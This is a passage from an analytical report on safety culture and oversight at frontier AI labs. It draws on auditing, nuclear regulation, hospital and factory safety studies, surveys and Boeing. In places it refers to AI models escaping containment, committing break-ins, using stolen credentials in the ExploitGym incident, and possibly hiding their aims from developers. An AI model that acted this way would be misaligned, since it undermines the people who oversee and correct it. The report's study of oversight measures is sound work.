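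Companies also usually choose and pay their auditors. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company. It approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between labs and auditors. Until such safeguards exist, a lab can look for the most lenient auditor. The six companies also had to find auditors within four weeks of announcing their deadline, and few auditors have experience with AI.

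Government inspectors have their own weaknesses. In 1987 an NRC official who thought the agency had given in to industry pressure asked, "Who the hell is regulating who?" (POGO, *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*). The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) thought the NRC's safety culture might be as bad as that of the troubled plants it had helped to fix. Politicians can weaken a regulator too. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026) reports that participants in a February 2026 discussion at Columbia University warned that recent developments had challenged the NRC's independence. A lab would have even more chance to influence its regulator, because it employs most of the people who understand its models.

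Antitrust law is an obstacle for any plan in which the labs restrain one another. Two competitors that agree to delay their products look much like a cartel, even if their reason is safety. In September some chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit may fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives out of safety talks with competitors. American utilities had less to fear from antitrust law in 1979 because most had regional monopolies. Labs would face less legal risk if a government set the rule, or if auditors checked each company separately against a published standard, because the labs would not have to agree on anything with one another.

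The oil industry's experience suggests how hard INPO is to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the presidential commission considered recommending a similar body for oil. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Oil & Gas Journal pointed out that oil had many more companies than nuclear power, more varied technology, valuable trade secrets and more antitrust trouble. Frontier labs share most of these problems, but there are only a handful of labs, few enough for their chief executives to meet as a group. The labs don't have to pay for one another's accidents. A law modelled on Price-Anderson would make them do so, which would give each a reason to care about safety at the weakest lab.

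Outside pressure can also slow learning. A lab that expects a fine for every escape it reports may look less hard for escapes, or have lawyers edit its incident reports. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential so that utilities will speak openly, but this leaves the public having to trust INPO. A transport board publishes its findings but keeps them out of lawsuits. Either approach would probably get more candour from a lab than a regulator that relied on fines alone, although a lab that ignored a known danger should still be fined.

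### Whether safety staff should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a contributor to *Frontier AI Auditing*, published an essay urging safety-minded employees to leave the frontier labs. Leaving puts outside pressure on a lab without requiring a new law. Labs compete hard for skilled researchers, and a well-known safety team helps to reassure customers, recruits and governments. If working there mostly makes a reckless company look responsible, resigning deprives the company of credibility it needs.

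The argument against leaving is that it removes dissent from where decisions are made. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, argues that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, though they would have complained most effectively. A lab can replace a worried engineer with a less worried one, who may not report the next message board. Departures would also hurt auditors, who need people inside willing to answer their questions. METR's researchers, for example, spoke in some depth with nine people at OpenAI.

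The best evidence that staff can force a lab to change a decision comes from OpenAI in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees said they might quit unless he came back, and he returned within five days. But they were nearly the whole company, they were supporting their chief executive, and many stood to gain financially from his return. A few safety researchers who resign one at a time have much less leverage. They would have more if they agreed in advance on what would make them all resign, such as the lab overruling its head of safety without giving a written reason, and stayed to argue their case until that happened.

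## Whether a safety culture can be changed on purpose

The staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 reversed one decision in five days. Changing how thousands of people routinely treat danger is harder, and all five views of reform assume that a company can do it on purpose. NASA, BP and Microsoft each tried after a failure, but each changed many things at once under public scrutiny, so their histories cannot show which change mattered.

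Better evidence comes from factories and hospitals, where researchers have introduced a programme to some teams and compared them with others. It suggests that managers can change staff behaviour within a few months. There is much less evidence that the change lasts or prevents disasters.

### What supervisors talk about

Dov Zohar, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, thinks workers learn from everyday conversations what their employer really wants. If a supervisor asks about the schedule every day and about safety once a month, the crew will conclude that the schedule matters more, regardless of company policy.

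*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) tested whether workers would behave more safely if their supervisors talked with them about safety more often. Eighteen work groups in a metal-processing plant took part, with 18 others as controls. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers what they had last discussed with their supervisor, and each supervisor in the programme received a weekly report on how often the answer was safety. The share of conversations about safety rose from 9% to 58%. Minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs, while the control groups did not change.

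Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, tried a cheaper version at a company that builds parts of large metal structures. They randomly assigned 26 supervisors to two groups. In one group, graduate students with about an hour's training met privately with each supervisor twice, six weeks apart, and showed them how their workers had rated their recent messages. Two outside inspectors, who did not know which teams were in the programme, scored each team's protection against hazards on a ten-point scale. The average rose from 6.0 to 7.8 in the feedback group and fell from 6.2 to 6.1 in the other.

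The inspectors' scores are the most persuasive result, because workers who like their supervisor's new manner might give better survey answers without working more safely. But the study had only 13 supervisors in each group, and the last measurements came only six to eight weeks after the programme ended. The researchers had planned to return after a year but had to cancel when the company changed hands. The paper also reports, without explanation, average scores of about 0.8 for messages about teamwork, on a scale that starts at 1.

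Supervisors in the feedback group also emphasized speed much less, and their workers reported a lighter workload. The paper does not report whether output changed, which a lab's managers would ask about first.

An earlier set of studies at an oil refinery and two food plants, reported in Zohar and Luria's *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (2003), found no loss of output. The studies had no control groups, but they followed each site for four months after the programme ended. They also involved the supervisors' own managers, who saw the figures every two weeks and had to respond to them. In the refining section, the share of exchanges that touched on safety rose from about 35% to 50% during the programme, then kept rising to about 70%. Unsafe acts, such as using tools that could make sparks, fell from about 20% to almost none.

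A dairy plant did less well. Workers were supposed to keep certain doors shut, so a forklift driver had to stop, open the door, drive through, stop again and close it. Many jammed the doors open instead, and were still doing so about 40% of the time at the end of the study. Zohar and Luria think this habit changed least because the safe alternative slowed people down the most, and halting a training run slows people down much more.

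*Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) studied a similar programme among 520 employees of five health care organisations. Safety climate and behaviour were better afterwards in the group that received the programme than in the control group, though the two groups had been similar beforehand.

### Michigan and the attempt to match it

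The best-known hospital programme began in Michigan in 2003 and aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, which are tubes that end in or near the heart. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) followed 103 intensive care units that promoted five procedures, including hand washing and cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine. The units used a checklist, and staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in an emergency.

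The units had also begun a programme to improve their safety culture, in which staff were meant to learn from one failure a month and work with a senior hospital executive. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days after 16 to 18 months. According to NEJM Clinician, a later study of 90 of the original units found that the reductions had lasted another 18 months.

Nobody knows how much the culture programme contributed, because every unit received it together with the checklist and the other measures. The study also had no control group, the units chose when to start, and 48 of them supplied no figures from before the programme. However, Jill Marsteller and colleagues later ran a randomised trial of the same approach in 45 American intensive care units, some of which started later than others. Infections fell further in the units that started first, so the package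 as a whole probably works.

England then tried to repeat the result in more than 200 units between 2009 and 2011, in a programme called Matching Michigan. Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, but the units joined in four waves, and those still waiting improved as quickly as those already taking part. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) adds that infections acquired elsewhere, which the programme did not target, fell at the same rate.

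To find out why, the researchers spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme. One of the 17 had transformed its practices, five had strengthened work they were already doing, and 11 had changed little. English hospitals had been under government pressure over infections for years, and many staff saw the programme as one more order from above. The units barely carried out the culture component. Only three of the 17 handed out the safety survey, and only two consistently used the checklist while inserting a catheter. The English results therefore show how hard it is to get a culture programme adopted, but provide little evidence about the effects of such a programme when staff take it up.

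Staff in the unit that did transform itself had not known how high their infection rate was, and the figures shocked them. A determined senior doctor had nurses watch every insertion and interrupt anyone who made a mistake, including senior doctors.

Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) warned in *Explaining Michigan* that hospitals might copy the checklist and miss what made it work. They thought the Michigan units had improved partly because they were in frequent contact and felt pressure to keep up with their peers. This explanation is plausible, but they developed it after seeing the results, and two of the five had helped to run the programme.

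| Study | Design | Sample | Main result | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zohar | Controlled experiment | 36 work groups | Fewer minor injuries | After the programme; length varied by measure |
| Zohar and Luria | Before and after, no controls | 3 plants, 49 supervisors | Fewer unsafe acts | 4 months after |
| Zohar and Polachek | Randomised | 26 supervisors | Better inspection scores | 6–8 weeks after |
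| Bronkhorst and colleagues | Controlled field experiment | 520 employees | Better climate and reported behaviour | After the programme |
| Pronovost and colleagues | Before and after, no controls | 103 units | Infections down by two thirds | 18 months, later extended to 36 |
| Matching Michigan | Four waves, not randomised | Over 200 units | No clear gain over the existing trend | 20 months of data |

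### What the reviews found

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked for studies of attempts to change organisational culture in health care. For its 2011 review, Elena Parmelli and colleagues screened 4,239 records and found no study that met the review's standards. In 2013 Sallie Weaver and colleagues used looser criteria to review 33 studies of programmes to promote a culture of safety in hospitals. Twenty-nine reported some improvement in culture or patients' outcomes, but most only compared measurements from before and after the programme, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak.

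Hospitals are difficult to change, so 29 successes out of 33 may overstate how often these programmes work, especially since those that fail are less likely to be published. Controlled studies have found weaker effects. When Amirta Benning and colleagues compared four British hospitals in a large safety programme with 18 that had not joined, they found little extra improvement in the participating hospitals.

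Outside health care, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022) found ten studies of programmes aimed at safety climate, only one of them a randomised trial. It found no studies on changing safety culture. So even the best studies show changes in how people behave and what they think their supervisor wants, and it is mostly a guess whether their underlying assumptions changed too.

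### Why programmes get too much credit

If every unit in England had joined on the same day, the figures would have been seen as a great success. A background trend like that is easy to miss at a frontier lab, because the months after an accident would bring many other changes, such as new software, worried customers, nervous staff and perhaps a new law.

Chance also makes any reform that follows a disaster look more effective than it is. Suppose a lab averages two serious escapes a year, with the number varying at random, and starts a culture programme after a year with six. Even if the programme does nothing, the lab has about a 98% chance of having fewer than six the next year.

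Another problem is that the Michigan units volunteered. The lab teams that volunteer for a safety programme would probably be those that need it least. Good results from them would be weak evidence that the programme would work for a team that is behind on a release and wants to be left alone.

Short follow-up may be the limitation that matters most for a lab. A supervisor can learn new habits in six weeks, but that is too soon to tell whether they will last through a missed deadline or a new boss.

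### What the stronger programmes have in common

The more convincing programmes gave managers repeated feedback on something specific, and someone else collected the data. In a 2016 talk, Zohar recommended following a leadership workshop with personal feedback so that new behaviour becomes habit. In Michigan, infection-control staff from outside the unit counted infections, and each team saw its figures every month. In England, by contrast, units could choose how to count infections, and some dismissed high figures as bad data.

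People with authority also have to take part. Zohar and Luria had section managers question supervisors about their figures, and suspect this is why the improvement continued after the researchers left. A nurse can interrupt a doctor more easily if the most senior doctor has asked nurses to do so.

This takes little effort. A lab could ask a few engineers each week what their team lead last talked to them about, and show the lead the answers.

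### How a lab differs from a ward

The programmes worked by getting people to do things that experts already knew to be safe. A frontier lab is in a weaker position.

| | Factories and wards in these studies | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Familiar, such as sparks and infected catheters | Partly unknown, and different with each new model |
| Feedback | Minor injuries and infections are common enough to count | Small escapes may be countable, but catastrophes have no track record |
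| Standard procedures | Five agreed steps for catheters | Good ones for isolating a network, none that guarantees a model's aims |
| Staff | Nine years' average service at Zohar and Polachek's plant | Most of OpenAI's staff joined after November 2023 |
| Freedom | Little reason to vary the procedure | Researchers are paid to try new things |
| AI agents | None | Agents do a growing share of the work |

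Rapid growth would dilute any programme. If a lab doubles its staff in a year, half the people there at the end of the year will have missed whatever happened at the start. The lab would have to repeat the feedback indefinitely, and new managers would need it most.

Research freedom is less of an obstacle to changing safety culture than it seems. Virologists choose their own questions, but they can't decide to study a dangerous virus on an open bench. An AI lab could likewise let researchers test any idea but dictate how they isolate the test.

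The idea of safety culture is harder to apply to AI agents. Their habits come from training, so a supervisor can't change them by talking to them about safety. A lab can change every copy of a model at once, which a hospital can't do with its nurses, but a bad change also reaches every copy. Culture matters most among the people in charge of the agents. An engineer who oversees dozens of them will see odd behaviour every day, and may come to treat it as normal much faster than NASA's managers came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings.

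### What labs can borrow from older industries

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that it needs its own safety science, because hazards such as constant rush recur across industries. The US Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE to check work on submarine hulls after the *Thresher* sank in 1963. The Navy has lost one submarine at sea since then, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had returned to service after an overhaul from which the Navy cut safety work. An AI lab can also notice when it cuts its own checks to meet a deadline, even if it has no theory of machine intelligence.

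However, the Navy knew what to check for. Engineers understood how steel, welds and pipes behave under pressure, and SUBSAFE made sure that shipyards acted on that knowledge. Nuclear power and aviation also built their rules on well-understood physics and decades of operation. Nobody can yet write an equivalent checklist for making sure that a very capable model won't deceive its developers, so a lab could follow its procedures perfectly and still have the wrong procedures.

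Each argument is right about a different kind of danger. Most of what went wrong with ExploitGym involved network access, stolen credentials and ignored alerts. Computer security has long had standard answers to those problems, so getting people to follow known procedures would help a lot. If a model hides its aims, following procedures would help mainly by making staff report surprises and stop while they investigate, which is useful but doesn't replace knowing how to make the model safe.

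Kroll and colleagues also repeat Silbey's warning that a company can't simply install a culture as it would an operating system. The experience of the English hospitals that received the Michigan programme ready-made probably supports this.

### Whether good organisation can prevent every disaster

Some researchers doubt that any culture could make certain technologies safe. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, where trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. Perrow also thought the two properties require opposite kinds of management, because people need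 freedom to work out a puzzling fault but need to follow a drill when trouble spreads fast.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to operate safely despite the risks, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. Their staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and, in an emergency, let whoever knew most decide, regardless of rank. Karl Weick, a psychologist who worked with Roberts, emphasised how seriously these organisations took small failures. On one carrier, a seaman reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on shore while the crew searched, and the next day it formally commended the seaman.

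Aircraft carrier crews are young and change all the time, so a lab can't use high turnover as an excuse. But the Navy trains its crews in procedures that change slowly, on aircraft that other people have designed and tested, while a lab invents the systems it operates.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed planes. An officer stopped them before they took off. Sagan sided mostly with Perrow, because a safety system had created the danger. La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had described what reliable organisations do and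 had never claimed that accidents could be eliminated.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports each side. The agents' message board is the kind of unplanned interaction Perrow had in mind. But a crew trained to stop work when a tool goes missing might well have stopped ExploitGym after the alert of 27 June.

The disagreement affects what a lab should do first. If Perrow is right, it should simplify the technology by connecting fewer systems, slowing down its runs and ruling out some experiments. The Berkeley research gives more hope for training and shared authority. A lab can do both, and simpler systems would also give a well-trained team more time to react. Neither theory gives a reason to think that good habits alone would keep a much more dangerous model under control.

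### A trial inside a lab

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a new stop procedure works. The procedure lets anyone on a team halt a run for a day by writing one sentence of explanation. The lab randomly divides its 24 teams that run AI agents into four groups of six, and another group adopts the procedure every eight weeks.

| Group | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 9–16 | Weeks 17–24 | Weeks 25–32 | Weeks 33–40 |
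|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | New | New | New | New |
| B | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| C | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| D | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

In a stepped-wedge trial, every team eventually gets the procedure, and those still waiting show what would have happened without it. The design can reveal that an intervention doesn't work. In *Multifaceted intervention to reduce haemodialysis catheter related bloodstream infections*, Kotwal, Cass and colleagues (2022) used it to test a package of measures for dialysis patients and found that the package did not reduce infections.

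Real escapes are too rare to use as the measure, so the lab would run drills. Twice in each eight-week period, security staff would plant harmless signs of an escape in a team's logs and record whether the team halted the run within 30 minutes. They would also plant some alerts with an innocent explanation, because otherwise a team that stopped for every alert would get a perfect score.

This gives 240 escape drills, 120 under each procedure. If the new procedure raised the share of correct halts from 50% to 75%, a simple comparison would need about 58 drills per procedure for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial needs many more because drills in the same team tend to have similar results and all the teams may improve over time.

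To avoid bundling measures together as Michigan did, the lab could also give feedback to half the teams in each group. Every two weeks, the team lead and the lead's manager would see how staff thought the lead had responded to their latest doubts. The lab could then compare the stop procedure alone with the procedure plus feedback, though this comparison would be less precise.

Outsiders should draw the random order, score the drills without knowing which procedure each team used, and publish their plan before the first result. The lab should also repeat the drills a year later, including some in the week before a release, when halting is hardest.

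Staff talk to each other and move between teams, so the waiting groups in such a trial may start to copy the new procedure, making it look less effective than it is. A lab can't give half its teams a different chief executive or board, so it can't test an independent head of safety this way. It also shouldn't make any team wait for a repair it already knows is urgent.

The lab would have to decide beforehand what counts as failure. If the teams still waiting for the procedure improve as fast as the others, the lab should conclude, as in England, that it cannot credit the procedure with the improvement. If correct halts rise and then fall back within a year, the procedure changed behaviour only while someone was paying attention.

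## What surveys, interviews and audits can show about a culture

A drill can show whether a team halts a run, but not what its members were thinking when they hesitated. Most companies that want to know start with a staff survey, because it is cheap and gives managers a number to track from year to year. That number measures only safety climate but is still useful if the company knows what it is based on.

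### How answers become a score

The best example for a lab comes from nuclear power, where researchers surveyed almost a whole industry. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, covered 63 American nuclear sites, all but two of those then operating. In the summer of 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to answer online, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. People marked how far they agreed with statements like these on a seven-point scale:

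- "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals"
- "Personnel promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety"
- "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns"

The researchers began with 110 statements and cut them to 60, dropping those that confused people, repeated one another or had little to do with the rest. The site's score was the average of everyone's answers.

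An average like this describes a group only if its members roughly agree. Suppose two teams of eight respond to the first statement. Everyone on one team answers 5. On the other team, four people answer 7 and four answer 3. Both teams average 5. A common index of agreement compares the spread of the real answers with the spread of random ones:

agreement = 1 − (variance of the answers ÷ variance of random answers)

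Answers chosen at random on a seven-point scale would have a variance of 4. The united team's answers have a variance of 0, so its agreement is 1. The divided team's answers have a variance of 4, so its agreement is 0. Researchers usually want agreement of at least 0.70 before they treat a team's average as describing the whole team. But a lab should examine the divided team's answers before discarding its score, because the four people who answered 3 may be the ones on call at night.

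Morrow and colleagues also checked how much the sites differed. Their figures imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual answers was between sites, so two people at the same site disagreed nearly as much as two people at different sites. The site scores were fairly reliable, at about 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because averaging 46 people's answers evens out many individual differences. With eight people and the same 6%, the reliability would be about 0.32, so a small change in a small team's score may mean nothing.

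### What a score predicts

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined the results of 90 studies, mostly from factories, hospitals, construction and energy.

| Whose answers | Correlation of climate with safe behaviour | Correlation of climate with accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Groups | 0.51 | −0.39 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation two measures have in common. A group's climate score therefore accounts for about 15% of the differences in accidents. That is respectable for a questionnaire, but it leaves most of the differences unexplained.

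The figure of 0.49 probably makes surveys look better than they are. In the studies of individuals, 92% of the outcome measures were self-reports, and someone who wants to look good can give favorable answers to both the survey questions and the outcome questions. The group figure for accidents is more trustworthy because it comes mostly from official records, although it covers only 421 groups.

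Accidents also affect the score. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards. Past injuries predicted a group's climate score (−0.29) slightly better than the score predicted later injuries (−0.24). People who have just seen a colleague hurt rate their employer's safety lower. A lab's first score after a serious incident will therefore probably be low, and later scores may rise as memories fade, whatever managers do.

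Beus and colleagues also found that answers about managers' commitment to safety were among the best predictors of later injuries. Including questions about how dangerous the job is made surveys look better than they were, because dangerous work injures people even under good managers. A lab would learn more by asking how a team lead reacted to the last odd result than by asking whether agent tests are risky.

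Newer studies have not settled whether a poor safety climate leads to injuries or injuries lower climate scores. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, which covered 1,203 building workers in Ethiopia in 2023, found that a low climate score was associated with 1.53 times the odds of an injury in the past year, but those injuries came before the survey. Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2019), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, pointed out that researchers also disagree about whether to ask every industry the same questions. Nobody seems to have tested a published questionnaire against incidents at AI labs.

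### Nuclear plants' scores and their performance

Morrow and colleagues compared each site's score with 11 measures of its performance in the year of the survey and the year after. These are some of the results.

| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Rate of human error | −0.36 | −0.22* |
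| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11* | −0.31 |
| Staff accident rate | 0.01* | −0.25* |

*Not statistically significant.

Sites with better scores generally had fewer problems. But the overall score correlated significantly with only three of the 11 measures in both years, and it didn't correlate significantly with the staff accident rate in either year. BP had relied on a similar measure of accidents at Texas City before the explosion.

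The statements about personal responsibility were the least useful. Nearly everyone agreed that raising concerns was their job, with an average of 6.54 out of 7, so the answers barely distinguished good plants from bad ones. Statements about whether people question things and report problems were more useful. Plants with lower scores on these tended to have more complaints to the regulator in both years, perhaps because staff who get no answer inside the plant take their concerns to the regulator.

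One survey and two years of results cannot show that culture caused the difference, since a rich, well-run plant might have both happier staff and newer pumps. There is also no accepted score above which a culture counts as healthy, so a lab that matched the average of 5.61 could not conclude much from it.

Some of these correlations lasted a year, which is a little surprising. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) used data from 42 sites at a chemical manufacturer and found that a survey predicted incidents best within a month and no longer predicted them by the fourth month, according to Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*. The two results may be compatible, because differences between whole plants can persist for years while the risk of an incident at one site changes from month to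 month. An annual survey could then help to rank companies but give little warning of when an incident is likely.

Nobody is obliged to act on a bad score, also. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission surveys its own staff, and Lochbaum reported in *Chillin' at the NRC* that 39% did not believe they could take the truth up the chain of command. He complained that the commission had made troubled plants fix their cultures, but only had to repeat its own survey every few years.

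### How a rising average can hide a worsening team

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and all of them answer a survey before and after a year of reform. The figures are invented.

| Group | People | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, sales and support | 600 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Research | 360 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent testing | 40 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Whole company | 1,000 | 5.28 | 5.60 |

The chief executive can truthfully say that safety climate has improved. But most of the gain comes from people in sales and support, who may have liked the new training and take no part in dangerous tests. The score of the team that runs the agents has fallen by 1.4 points. Even if all 40 members of that team had given the lowest possible answer to every question, the company's average would still have risen, to 5.48.

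The next survey could be even more misleading. If 30 of the testers average 5.0 and the other ten average 1.4, the team's score is 4.1. If those ten resign, the score rises to 5.0, although nobody has changed their mind. A lab that has lost safety staff should therefore report how the people who left had answered, or at least interview them.

Publishing a score for each team would solve part of the problem, but it conflicts with confidentiality. Employers often withhold results for very small groups so that nobody can work out who gave which answer, and a lab's most dangerous work may involve only six or eight people. An outside body could hold the individual answers and show small teams' results only to the board's safety committee.

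### What interviews add

An interviewer can follow up on an answer. Most engineers will probably say yes if asked whether they could stop a test, so it is more useful to ask when they last wanted to stop one, what they did and what their manager said. The interviewer can then look up that test in the logs and ask the manager what happened.

Interviews are better for discovering a belief than for counting how many people hold it, so it makes sense to combine them with a survey. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* describes six years of assessments that combined a questionnaire for the workforce with individual interviews for managers and group discussions for other staff. Separating managers from other staff matters because people are unlikely to criticise a boss who is sitting beside them.

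### What Boeing wrote and what its staff believed

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. On 29 October 2018, a false reading set it off on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set it off again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people. American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months.

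A Boeing survey in November 2016 had already picked up part of the problem. It covered the employees who check the company's aircraft on behalf of the FAA, the aviation regulator, but are paid by Boeing. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey showed that many of the people responsible for catching faults like the one in MCAS felt pressured, although it could not have revealed that fault itself.

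After the crashes, Boeing set up a board safety committee, a central safety office and a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up. Congress ordered an independent review in December 2020, and a panel of experts began work in 2023. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, examined seven surveys and held over 250 interviews.

The panel's report, published on 26 February 2024, described a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. Boeing had written procedures for managing safety, but these were complicated and kept changing, and staff at different sites were unsure of their role in them. Some employees doubted that the reporting system would protect them. Boeing had also reorganised the unit that checks aircraft for the FAA to shield its members from pressure. The panel accepted that this helped. But it found that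 managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who loses work first, which the new organisation chart alone would probably not have shown.

On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the report came out, a door plug (a section of wall that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel had already gathered most of its evidence and did not investigate the accident, so hindsight is unlikely to explain the panel's findings.

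The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair rivets, but nobody made the record that Boeing's rules required, so no inspector knew to check the bolts. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also criticised the FAA's supervision.

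A reviewer reading Boeing's files could have found the rule about records and no sign that anyone had broken it. Somebody has to compare the paperwork with the aircraft, or watch people work, to discover that a record is missing. FAA inspectors did this after the accident. The New York Times reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks on its 737 production, and that mechanics at its supplier Spirit AeroSystems had used a hotel key card to test a door seal.

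The old pressure had not gone away either. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee, trying to keep to the delivery schedule, had pressed one of the company's FAA-authorised checkers to approve a 737 MAX that the checker had judged not to meet the standards. The alleged incident came about seven years after the survey in which 39% had complained of undue pressure.

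In October 2025 the FAA reviewed Boeing's production lines and let it build 42 737 MAX planes a month instead of 38. In November a federal judge dismissed the criminal case over the crashes at the Justice Department's request, but criticised a settlement that let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having the independent monitor that prosecutors had once wanted.

### Grading what AI companies have written

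Outsiders need a lab's permission to survey or interview its staff at work, so they have mostly graded published documents. Stelling and colleagues included three criteria for "risk culture" in their ratings of companies' safety frameworks. They looked for leaders' stated commitment to managing risk, signs that staff think about risk in their daily work, and protection for people who speak up. A company scores 0% if its framework does not mention the subject and 100% if the treatment is exemplary.

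NVIDIA scored highest for daily work, at 75%, because its framework describes safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. On leadership, xAI received 50%, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". According to the same study, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share test results.

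Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks because these are formal promises, which outsiders can hold a company to. A research paper may describe something a company did only once, and counting every publication would favour companies that publish a lot. But the method gives a low score to a careful company with thin documents and a high score to a careless company with a good writer. It also doesn't measure whether a promised process is any good, so a company that commits to an outside audit gets credit even if it then hires an incompetent auditor.

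Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall scores, at 34% and 33%. In 2026 they also appear to have disclosed more break-ins by their models than the other ten companies. These disclosures don't make the ratings worthless, because both labs searched their old test runs and the others may not have looked as hard. But until labs count and report incidents in the same way, nobody can check the ratings against performance as Morrow and colleagues did for nuclear plants.

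The ratings also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that no longer commits the company to pause on its own. SaferAI, which carried out the study, disclosed in it that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed an auditing plan that would let outsiders check a company's conduct. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture in depth, while software continuously monitored the systems that change from day to day. The auditors could set their own criteria instead of checking the company against its own. The board would receive the full report, and the public could see a version without the sensitive details.

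An auditor could check whether OpenAI follows its new 30-minute rule for pausing work after a severe alert, while the framework graders could only note that the rule exists. The auditor could review every such alert from the past six months, count how many led to a pause, and ask the people on duty about the ones that did not.

### How results go wrong

Managers can raise a survey score without changing anything else. They can send out the questionnaire just after bonuses arrive, hint that a bad result will hurt the department, or choose who takes part. Paying managers for high scores would encourage these tactics. Scores are harder to manipulate when outsiders select participants at random, as in the nuclear study, but fewer than half of the people invited to that study replied. The rest may have been busy or may have been the most discontented.

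Fear of being identified can distort survey results even if nobody is cheating. IAEA's *Safety Culture Perception Survey*, a sample report for a fictional nuclear plant, breaks down respondents by department, type of work and whether they supervise others. At a lab, those three answers together might fit only one person. An engineer who has seen colleagues dismissed may also doubt that a survey taken on the company's own computers is anonymous. Fear affects other records too. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus.

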